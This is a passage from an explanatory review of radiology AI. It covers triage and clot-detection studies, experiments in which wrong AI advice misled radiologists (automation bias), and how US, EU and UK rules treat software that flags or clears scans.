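Comparing the software's speed with radiologists' makes the benefit look larger. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* covers 375 emergency patients and reports that the software took an average of 11.9 minutes to produce a result, while radiologists took 70.9. The 59-minute difference would help patients only if someone acted on the software's result before the radiologist's report, or if it led the radiologist to read the scan sooner.

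Studies of suspected lung clots are similarly mixed. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time (2025)* lists three earlier studies in which the time to report a clot fell by 7, 8 and 12 minutes. Only the 12-minute reduction was statistically significant. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, the study with the 8-minute reduction, by Steven Rothenberg and colleagues, found no improvement in radiologists' accuracy or in the number of clots they missed.

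Strokes caused by a blocked artery may be an exception. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a study in which software cut the time from scan to notifying the stroke team by 22 minutes, and the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by 23 minutes. An alert that reaches the treating team can save time even when the radiologist is already quick.

### Clots that nobody was looking for

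Radiologists miss many more unexpected clots than suspected bleeds, so software has many more missed clots to find. *When Cancer Clots*, a review of clots in cancer patients, reports miss rates as high as 50–79% for lung clots on routine scans.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis* (2023), Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues tested Aidoc's software for detecting these clots at a cancer centre with a backlog of unread scans. They compared three 15-week periods, covering 11,736 chest CTs. In the first, radiologists worked as usual. In the second, the centre told them to check every new scan for clots, without software. In the third, the software marked suspected clots in bright colour on the reading list and highlighted them on the images.

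| | Usual reading | Human triage | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,837 | 3,920 | 3,979 |
| Scans with a known clot | 51 | 54 | 38 |
| Median wait before a radiologist opened them | 5.4 days | 3.5 days | 87 minutes |

Radiologists missed 47 of the 105 clots in the first two periods (44.8%) and one of the 38 in the third (2.6%). The software had flagged that one too. Asking radiologists to look for clots did not clearly shorten the wait, probably because checking every scan took so much time.

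The waiting times understate the benefit because they end when a radiologist opens the scan. In the first two periods, the radiologist often missed the clot, so those patients got no diagnosis. However, the periods were months apart, and staffing or other changes could have affected the waits. Topff and colleagues warn that hospitals without a backlog should expect a much smaller time saving.

About four in five of the software's flags were correct, a far higher share than for the older American mammogram software. This probably made radiologists more willing to check each flag.

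A newer study from Dublin found a smaller gain in a general hospital. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) compared the last four months of 2022, before the hospital installed Aidoc's software, with the same months of 2023. Radiologists reported unexpected clots on 17 of 4,888 scans before (0.35%) and 35 of 5,523 after (0.63%). At the earlier rate, they would have found about 19 in the second period, so the gain was roughly 16 patients.

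The software had flagged only 21 of the 35. O'Herlihy and colleagues suggest that its presence also prompted radiologists to look harder at the lung arteries. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the mix of scans changed between the two years, so part of the increase may not be due to the software.

A second study led by Savage, on unexpected lung clots, had different results from the one on bleeds. It found no significant change in report times, according to *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. But *When Cancer Clots* describes what seems to be the same study and reports that radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80% to 96%.

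Finding more clots does not always help patients. In Dublin, the number found in the smaller arteries rose from 6 to 26, while the number in the main and lobar arteries fell from 11 to 9. Of the 48 clots that Topff's radiologists missed and the software found, 40 were in the smaller arteries. Doctors usually prescribe blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, and no trial has tested whether treatment helps patients with small unexpected clots. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients whose clots had gone unreported. Most of the clots shrank or disappeared without treatment, but almost a quarter of the patients had a clot that grew or developed a new one.

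### Software that looks for many conditions

In January 2026 the FDA cleared Aidoc's software to look for 11 more conditions on abdominal CTs. It had cleared three others earlier, so the single product now covers 14, according to Awesome Capital's *AI Model FDA-Cleared to Triage 14 Conditions* (2026). Aidoc says the software could act as a "safety net", but unlike Vara's safety-net alerts, its flags appear before the radiologist reads the scan. Imaging Technology News (2026) quotes a hospital executive who expects faster diagnoses and better outcomes. The Jerusalem Post notes that Aidoc supplied her statement.

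Broader software reduces the number of urgent conditions that nobody has prioritised, which was the main problem in the FDA researchers' simulation. But false alerts add up. Suppose the software checks for 14 conditions, correctly passes 99% of unaffected scans for each one, and makes its errors independently. Then:

- Share of disease-free scans with no alert = 0.99^14 = 87%
- Share with at least one false alert = 13%

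If the software correctly cleared only 95% of disease-free scans for each condition, 51% of those scans would carry a false alert, and moving flagged scans to the front of the queue would help very little. In one of Mastrianni and colleagues' simulations, patients with a blocked artery gained most when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of other scans. Above that rate, scans with false alerts delayed theirs. Hospitals can limit the problem by ranking the alerts, so that a burst artery comes before a less urgent finding.

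When a doctor orders a CT, a model from Stanford researchers estimates how likely the scan is to show something that needs action. It moves patients with a higher likelihood up the queue for the scanner. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* reports shorter waits in a simulation using nearly 314,000 emergency visits.

### What a missing alert means

A scan may have no alert because the disease is absent, because the software missed it or never analysed the scan, or because the software doesn't look for that condition. Manufacturers of triage products don't claim that an unflagged scan is normal.

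For brain bleeds, the chance that an unflagged scan shows one is easy to estimate. Suppose 20% of head CTs show a bleed, as in Savage's study, and the software performs like the average cleared product:

- Bleeds without an alert = 20% × (1 − 93.6%) = 1.3% of all scans
- Bleed-free scans without an alert = 80% × 93.4% = 74.7% of all scans
- Chance of a bleed without an alert = 1.3 / (1.3 + 74.7) = 1.7%, or about 1 in 60

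A risk of 1 in 60 is far too high to send a patient home without a careful reading of the scan. High overall agreement between software and radiologists can hide such a risk. Respiratory Therapy reports that the two agreed on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans for suspected lung clots, yet the software missed 15% of the confirmed clots.

The published studies offer some reassurance that radiologists don't assume a scan is normal when the software raises no alert. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 head CTs from 67 Moscow hospitals, of which 1,101 showed a bleed. The software missed 45 bleeds, and radiologists who could see its results caught all 45. The radiologists missed 12 others, even though the software had detected them. But using the software was optional, and radiologists who had not looked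 at its results could not have been misled by them.

Topff's figures allow a similar check. In the first two periods, radiologists working without the software found 8 clots that it would have missed, or 1.0 per 1,000 scans. In the third period, working with it, they found 4 such clots, again 1.0 per 1,000. If they had relaxed when no alert appeared, the rate should have fallen. However, the numbers are very small, and the researchers did not review scans that both the software and the radiologist had called negative, so they could not count clots that both had missed. Experiments that deliberately give readers wrong advice can measure false reassurance more directly.

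Even if radiologists don't take the absence of an alert as a sign that a scan is normal, they read unflagged scans later. In the third period of Topff's study, the scans with the four clots that the software missed waited between 21 hours and nearly nine days to be read, though at a centre with a five-day backlog they might have waited that long without the software.

Scans that the software never analyses are a less obvious danger. In Topff's third period, it failed to process 7.3% of scans, compared with 0.8% when the researchers ran it on old scans, and two of the unprocessed scans showed a clot. In Dublin, it failed to analyse 21.3% of scans, three of which showed a clot. Most of the Dublin failures were scans of the heart and neck arteries that the hospital's system had not sent to the right program, and staff corrected this fault only near the end of the study. Radiologists could have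 noticed it much sooner if the reading list had marked these scans "not analysed" instead of just showing no alert.

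## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

Hospitals keep clinicians in charge of the diagnosis partly so that someone will notice when the software is wrong. It is hard to tell in routine practice whether they do, because usually nobody knows at the time which results are wrong. Researchers have therefore shown readers incorrect AI results on scans with a known diagnosis. A false alert may persuade a reader that a healthy patient has disease, and a missing alert may lead a reader to miss disease they would otherwise have found. Experienced readers in these experiments resisted many of the false alerts but missed many more cancers when the software failed to mark them.

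### Wrong ratings on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but it didn't. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group of radiologists.

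| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled incorrectly. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the study's measure of bias, they scored 4.0 for these suggestions, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one.

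The scores of about 80% come from mammograms with correct suggestions, not from unaided reading, so the gap includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate. A wrong rating doesn't always affect the patient, because a radiologist can be one category out and still make the right decision about recall. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice, but it can't show how many cancers they would miss as a result.

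### When the software misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham, measured missed cancers directly. Ten readers from the English screening programme read 60 mammograms without software, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial product that outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 mammograms in which the software missed the cancer and another 14 from healthy women on which it raised false alerts.

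| Median result | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the 14 healthy women with false alerts | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers without the software, but only five or six with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, writes that unaided sensitivity was "32 percent higher", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or 82% in relative terms. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, which did not prevent this drop.

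The readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women when they had the software. Part of the fall in sensitivity may therefore have come from a general reluctance to recall anyone, rather than from trusting the software when it marked nothing. Every reader used the software in the second session, so the experiment can't separate the software's effect from other changes between the two sessions.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested something closer to a normal tag. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They read the films first without software, then in three sessions with a sham AI result of "normal" or "abnormal". The sham result was "normal" for four of the cancers. In the version of the experiment where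 the label came with no other marking, radiologists missed these cancers in 33.0% of readings, compared with 2.7% without the label. The results cover only five radiologists, because a sixth had guessed the purpose of the study, so the difference amounts to about six decisions out of 20.

The same problem occurred with older computer-aided detection. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Alberdi and others in which 46% of unaided readers recognised cancers that the software had missed, compared with 21% of a separate group who read with the software.

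The largest of these experiments, reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), used 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with Lunit's AI software. In the second session, they changed their assessment from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious 6 times. Most of the changes to normal were correct, but 57 were for women who had cancer.

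After consensus meetings, the team using the software missed 39 cancers it had found without it and found 16 it had missed without it, a net loss of 23. It also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Two of the three readers co-wrote the study, which is a weakness in a study of how readers behave.

### When the software raises a false alert

False alerts seem to mislead inexperienced readers most. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 scans of the arteries in the brain. The software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall, on ten of the scans. Each group in the table had three readers, who together made 30 judgements about the wrongly marked arteries.

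| Readers | Rated certainly normal, without software | Rated certainly normal, with software | Follow-up MRIs advised, without software | Follow-up MRIs advised, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Trusting the software misled inexperienced readers when its alerts were false, but it also helped them gain the most from correct alerts. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. False alerts would make up a larger share of all alerts in ordinary use than in the experiment, because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm.

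The radiologists in Bernstein's study were more experienced but still followed false alerts. For eight patients without cancer whose X-rays were falsely labeled "abnormal", they recommended a CT in 51.4% of decisions when they did not see the label and 86.0% when they did. The Nottingham readers, by contrast, recalled fewer healthy women when they saw false alerts than when they didn't.

This difference may be due to how each system presented its alerts. Bernstein's label was a plain verdict, while Lunit gave each marked region a score. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three regions on a healthy woman's mammogram, scoring two at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her without the software, but only two did with it. A low score beside a shadow that already worries a reader may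 well reassure them, even though the researchers count it as a false alert.

Many of the readers in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they trusted the manufacturer to have tuned the software for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. That attitude is reasonable if the software misses almost nothing, but it makes any miss more dangerous. The readers also said that the software's results encouraged complacency.

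### Where readers look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues used eye-tracking cameras to study how Transpara affects a reader's search. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with the software and without it.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast area covered by the reader's gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |
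| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |

The radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the tumours. Their area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy scan. The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance.

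A narrower search is efficient when the software has marked the right place, but it makes the reader less likely to find a tumour elsewhere. The improvement is an average over all 150 mammograms, so readers could still have done worse on the cancers that the software missed.

Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal scans, while high scores prompted a second look. The radiologists saw a risk category for the whole examination before they switched on the marks. In comments quoted in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), the researchers suggest that the radiologists searched in their usual way at first and then concentrated on the marked regions.

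The Nottingham readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions did. On cancers the software had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47, about 6% fewer, while their sensitivity fell by nearly half. They may often have looked at the tumour and then judged it harmless because the software had not marked it. But the fixation rate doesn't show where they looked, so they may instead have searched different parts of the image.

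*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, reports that when the software drew boxes around lesions, readers found them sooner but took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

### Second readers who distrusted the software

Some readers are more sceptical of software than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a French experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw boxes that a first reader had drawn, and could accept them, delete them or add their own. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or software from Hera-MI, chosen at random. The second readers knew which it was for half of the cases.

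After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the software rather than a human (odds ratio 2.14). Most of this advantage came from correcting false alarms. The table shows decisions for each breast, with human and AI first readers combined.

| First reader's result | Decisions | Overturned by second reader |
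|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Cancer correctly flagged | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Healthy breast correctly passed | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Despite this scepticism, final decisions were less accurate when the software read first (80.8% correct) than when a human did (85.0%). On its own, the software found about as many cancers as the human first readers, but it correctly passed only 71.5% of healthy breasts, while they passed 84.5%. The second readers removed many of the software's extra false alarms, but not enough to make up the difference.

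Scepticism also led the second readers to delete 13 correct cancer flags, all of them made by the software rather than by a radiologist. Most of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the software read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did.

This experiment shows that readers can resist wrong advice, but it doesn't contradict the Nottingham result. A reader can check a false alarm by looking inside the box, but to correct a missed cancer, the reader has to search the rest of the breast without knowing whether there is anything to find. In Nottingham too, readers using the software rejected more false alarms and missed more of the cancers it had not marked.

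The readers' preparation also differed. Sossavi's team gave its readers a summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes, and they then saw it make many false alarms. The first ten suggestions Dratsch's radiologists saw were all correct. Readers' trust in the software probably depends heavily on the mistakes they have seen it make.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert.

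### How far these results apply to real clinics

Cancers and software errors were far more frequent in the experiments than they would be in a screening programme. Two-thirds of the Nottingham mammograms showed cancer, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60. Dratsch's fake system was wrong on 12 of 40. Researchers need sets like these because a realistic set would need thousands of scans to include a few errors.

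Such sets change how people read scans. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could compare routine and laboratory readings of the same 758 mammograms because they had the original screening decisions.

| | Original screening | Experiment, without software | Experiment, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 |

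The researchers think their readers gradually noticed that cancer was common and began to recall more women. The readers also lacked the earlier mammograms that the original radiologists could see. The software's threshold came from ordinary screening, and readers who used it moved back towards their usual behaviour. The fall in sensitivity from 81% to 75% is therefore partly a correction of an artificially high starting point, and sensitivity might fall less in a real programme. The same could be true in Nottingham.

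Sossavi's readers also had an unusually low threshold for recalling women. If they had applied the same standards to a normal screening population, they would have recalled 16.8% of women after a human first reader and 20.8% after the software, compared with about 4% for PRAIM's radiologists.

Other differences from real clinics could make automation bias look smaller than it is. Radiologists have reason to stop trusting a system that makes repeated mistakes, and may put more trust in software that has worked well for them for years. Bernstein's radiologists often read on days without clinical work, so they were probably less tired than usual. But their mistakes couldn't harm patients, so they may also have been less careful. The effect in routine use could therefore be larger or smaller than in these experiments.

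Even a large bias need not outweigh the software's benefit. Suppose 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, the software misses 9 of them, and readers lose as much sensitivity on those 9 as they did in Nottingham. Then:

- Cancers lost = 9 × (71% − 39%) = 2.9
- Gain needed on the other 51 to make up for this = 2.9 / 51 = about 6 percentage points

That gain is plausible for software that marks suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues found a net rise of 5.5 points across all cancers, counting any such losses, although the rise could be due to chance. In MASAI, radiologists using the software found more cancers overall, so automation bias did not cancel the benefit there.

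Unlike an alert, a normal tag never points to a cancer. If it makes a reader less careful, the only offsetting benefit is the time and attention it frees for other scans. Showing readers normal tags is therefore harder to justify than showing them alerts, unless the tags save a lot of time.

### When the normal scans disappear

When AI removes normal scans, nobody reads them, so a misleading tag on those scans can't influence a radiologist. Removing them also makes cancer more common among the remaining scans, though usually not by enough to make readers much more alert. Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on the Evans experiment, points out in an editorial on the Gommers study, quoted by Hall, that removing half the scans would raise an American prevalence of 0.4% to at most 0.8%.

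Stronger filters change the list more. In AITIC, the share of scans with a known cancer rose from one in 124 to one in 47, and in MASAI's high-risk group it was one in 14. These shares are far below the one in two that Al-Bazzaz's readers saw. Those readers' very high recall rate therefore suggests that filtering could raise recall, but it is a poor guide to how much.

The effect is reversed on a list of tagged scans, where cancer is very rare (about one in 5,100 low-risk scans in MASAI) and the label suggests there is none. Programmes that keep a human reader for these scans as a safety measure are relying on that reader when a cancer is easiest to miss.

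The scans that remain after filtering are also harder on average. Nash and colleagues warn that a list of mostly complex or subtle cases could tire radiologists and lead to more mistakes. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal film will become less sure of what normal looks like, which could change how readily they call something abnormal. Trainees most need practice with normal films, since recognising a normal image can be harder than recognising disease. These concerns are reasonable, but Nash and colleagues offer no measurements.

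The nearest evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths in live video. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When working without the software, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures, and the fall was unlikely to be due to chance.

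However, the patients or other conditions could have changed between the two periods, and nobody has shown that the decline lasts. These doctors had also been using software that pointed things out to them, whereas a filter removes normal cases from what they see. The study makes it plausible that skills can decline quickly, but it doesn't show that a filter for normal scans would cause this.

### Showing the result later

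A reader who decides before seeing the software's result can't be influenced by it while searching the scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that readers examine the scan and record their opinion before the result appears. This is sensible, but none of these experiments compared showing the result early with showing it late. According to RSNA, Gommers and her colleagues are now studying whether to show the result at once or only when the reader asks for it.

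Delaying the AI result may not be enough to prevent errors, because a reader can still abandon a correct suspicion after seeing that the software marked nothing. The risk also depends on which decisions the reader can change after seeing the result. In PRAIM, the late alerts appeared only after a radiologist had called a scan normal, so they could lead the radiologist to add a suspicion but not to drop one.

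In the Swedish experiment, a rule like this would have blocked all 168 changes from suspicious to normal, keeping 57 correct suspicions of cancer and 111 false ones. A good consensus meeting can later remove many of the false suspicions, but it can't detect a cancer in a case that nobody refers to it.

### Explanations, training and labels

Results for better explanations are mixed. In one of Bernstein's sessions, the sham AI drew a box around the suspicious area on every film it called abnormal. Radiologists missed 20.7% of the wrongly cleared cancers in that session, compared with 33.0% when there were no boxes. This was surprising because the wrongly cleared films had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other films saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read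 the same films three times, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Sánchez is doubtful about explanations that a separate method produces after the software reaches its result. Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same result, and a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping the doctor recognise a mistake. AuntMinnieEurope reports that explanations helped less experienced readers most. Explanations are least useful when the software misses a cancer, because it has no suspicious region to show.

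Training has not yet been shown to protect doctors from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

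The evidence for telling readers where an opinion came from is stronger, because Sossavi's team decided at random when to do so. The second readers' correction rate was 19.1% when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the software, and 13.6% when they didn't. Disclosure is also easy. But it did not stop them from rejecting correct flags. Of the 13 cancers they deleted, seven were in cases where they knew the flag came from software.

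Whether the AI result stays in the patient's file may also affect radiologists' decisions. Radiologists in Bernstein's study recommended unnecessary CTs in 86.0% of the false-alert decisions when they believed the hospital would keep the AI result, and in 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. The researchers suspect that people are less willing to disagree with software when the disagreement is recorded. But the hospital needs that record to find out how often the software and the radiologists are wrong, so deleting it would be a poor remedy.

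### Returning some normal scans to the list

Nash and colleagues suggest mixing random normal films back into radiologists' lists, and giving trainees separate teaching lists of normal cases. Neither proposal has been tested in these experiments, but simple arithmetic shows what the first could achieve. In the earlier example of 10,000 screens, the filter left 4,000 scans for radiologists, 57 of them with cancer. If one in ten of the 6,000 tagged scans went back into the list:

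- Scans to read = 4,000 + 600 = 4,600
- Share with cancer = about 57 / 4,600 = 1.2%, down from 1.4%

The returned scans would add 15% to the number radiologists read but barely change the prevalence of cancer, so they would do little to offset the effect of prevalence on readers. They would still give radiologists regular practice with clearly normal scans, and if radiologists read them without a visible tag, the readings would provide an independent check on the filter.

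### Choosing a threshold for the reader and the software together

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can often dismiss false alerts. They also warn against adding more marks. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. For any given version of the software, missing fewer cancers means adding more marks. The older American software made so many marks that radiologists dismissed nearly all of them, including most of the useful ones.

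The Swedish experiment suggests that the threshold influences the reader's own standards too. On its own, Lunit's software had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% on those mammograms. When readers used it, their results moved towards the software's, with sensitivity falling from 81% to 75% and specificity rising from 67% to 86%. A threshold that works well when the software is tested alone may therefore be wrong when a person uses it, so a programme should choose the threshold by testing the software and reader together.

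In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists might not notice if an update to the software or the mammography machine made the results worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test the software on a separate set of images representing its own patients.

Such a test measures only the software. To find out whether radiologists catch its mistakes, a hospital could add old scans with known cancers and wrong AI tags to their daily lists, much as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with unlabelled mammograms. This would test radiologists during their normal work, at a realistic prevalence of cancer, without putting patients at risk. The test would take time because each list could include only a few of these scans before radiologists began to expect them.

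## Legal duties and liability when a finding is missed

A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert may have to defend that decision in court. Experiments with American mock jurors suggest that people judge a missed finding more harshly when software had flagged it, which gives radiologists a reason to accept alerts they don't believe. If a filter clears a diseased scan that nobody reads, it is much less clear who is liable. The United States has no device category for radiology software that clears scans by itself. At least two such products are certified in Europe, and in Britain a group of clinicians argues that radiation law forbids their use.

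### What American software may show a radiologist

Radiology AI usually reaches the American market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA sorts software that looks for disease into four categories.

| Category | What the software may show | What it leaves to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
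| Triage | That a scan may be urgent | Finding and interpreting any abnormality |
| Detection | Places that may be abnormal | Judging each mark and checking the rest of the image |
| Diagnosis | An assessment of a lesion the clinician has identified | The diagnosis and the treatment |
| Detection and diagnosis | Suspicious places and an assessment of them | The diagnosis and the treatment |

Triage software has the tightest limits. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, it may tell clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not mark a spot on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. The FDA product definition also bars it from reporting any other results of its analysis. Some products are cleared to do even less, such as Lunit's chest X-ray triage software, which may flag a film but not change its place in the queue, according to the clearance copied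 by Innolitics.

Several of the European systems would therefore need a different category in America. Topff's cancer centre used software that colour-coded scans with suspected clots on the reading list, as triage software is allowed to do, but it also highlighted the clots on the images, which is not allowed for triage software. Software with a safety-net alert that outlines a suspicious region would probably count as detection software. PRAIM's normal tag doesn't seem to fit any category, because it neither flags a scan as urgent nor describes a lesion.

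None of the four categories covers a scan that no person reads. The rule for diagnosis software, in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician. No title in eCFR's official list of radiology device types, current to July 2026, mentions autonomous reading.

This is a gap in the categories, and the FDA has filled a similar one before. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). IDx-DR went through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The first filter to clear mammograms or chest X-rays by itself would probably have to take the same route.

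### A failed attempt to loosen American review

In October 2025 the manufacturer Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some new products in all four categories from 510(k) review. The exemption would have applied to companies that already had a clearance for similar software, and would have required them to train users and monitor performance after sale. The existing limits on each category would have stayed, so the exemption would not have allowed scans to go unread.

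On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency did not accept an earlier clearance as proof that a company could test its next product properly. The agency had looked at several years of clearances under one product code and found that it had put every application on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software.

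The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. The FDA answered that a doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. The same objection applies to manufacturers' instructions, which generally make the clinician responsible for catching the software's errors, even though the clinician may have no way of recognising one in an individual patient. The Nottingham readers, for example, missed far more cancers when the software had not marked them.

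American products are still moving closer to automated reading. In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to its manufacturer, Aidoc (2026). The designation is meant to speed access to a product but does not authorize its sale. A clinician would still have to approve each report.

### European certificates and the AI Act

ChestLink has a class IIb CE mark for automatically reporting normal chest X-rays. MedTech Dive describes this class as medium to high risk. Vara's 2026 certificate for mammograms is in the same class but covers only organised screening, so the software may not clear the scan of a woman who has come in with a lump. The Next Web reports that Vara has not named the notified body (an organisation authorised to assess devices) that approved its product.

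The EU's AI Act will add further duties. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, as the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises. AI in medical devices of this kind counts as high-risk. The duty was due to apply sooner, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. CMS, a law firm, gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. (For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, it is 2 December 2027.)

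Article 14 also requires manufacturers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this approach for putting the duty mainly on manufacturers and paying too little attention to how a system's design and setting cause the bias. The experiments support this criticism, since wrong advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. A warning in the instructions will therefore probably do little. Hospitals also control some of the relevant conditions, such as whether radiologists read tagged scans in one batch and how much time they have for them.

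The warning about automation bias is even less useful when no reader opens the scan. People would have to oversee the filter as a whole instead of its individual results. Vara says that its monitoring system, which can return a site to full human reading, provides the oversight the Act will require. That claim is reasonable if oversight means being able to stop a filter that is going wrong, but much weaker if it means being able to correct a particular woman's result, since nobody looks at her scan.

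### Whether British law forbids automatic reports

In Britain, a manufacturer needs approval for its device, and a hospital that uses it on X-rays, CT scans or mammograms must follow the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R. Nash and colleagues argue that these regulations currently prohibit autonomous reporting.

Each imaging study must have an identified referrer, who requests it; a practitioner, who justifies the radiation exposure; and an operator, who carries out practical parts of the work. Nash and colleagues interpret the rules as requiring a human operator to sign the final report. The report must also be a recorded clinical evaluation, which includes what the image means for the patient and so depends on the reason for the request. ChestLink analyses only the image, so it cannot take into account that a patient smokes and has a cough.

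If both arguments are right, a hospital could not solve the problem by having a radiologist sign automatic reports in bulk, because the signature would record an evaluation that nobody had made. Removing the requirement for a human signature would solve it only if the software could also take account of the request or the law accepted a narrower kind of report.

The same reasoning would allow some filters, such as GEMINI's "triage negatives" arrangement, because a person reads every mammogram before the software replaces the second reader. It would not allow AITIC's strategy of leaving low-risk scans unread. The English screening programme's rule requiring two human readers is a separate obstacle to GEMINI's arrangement.

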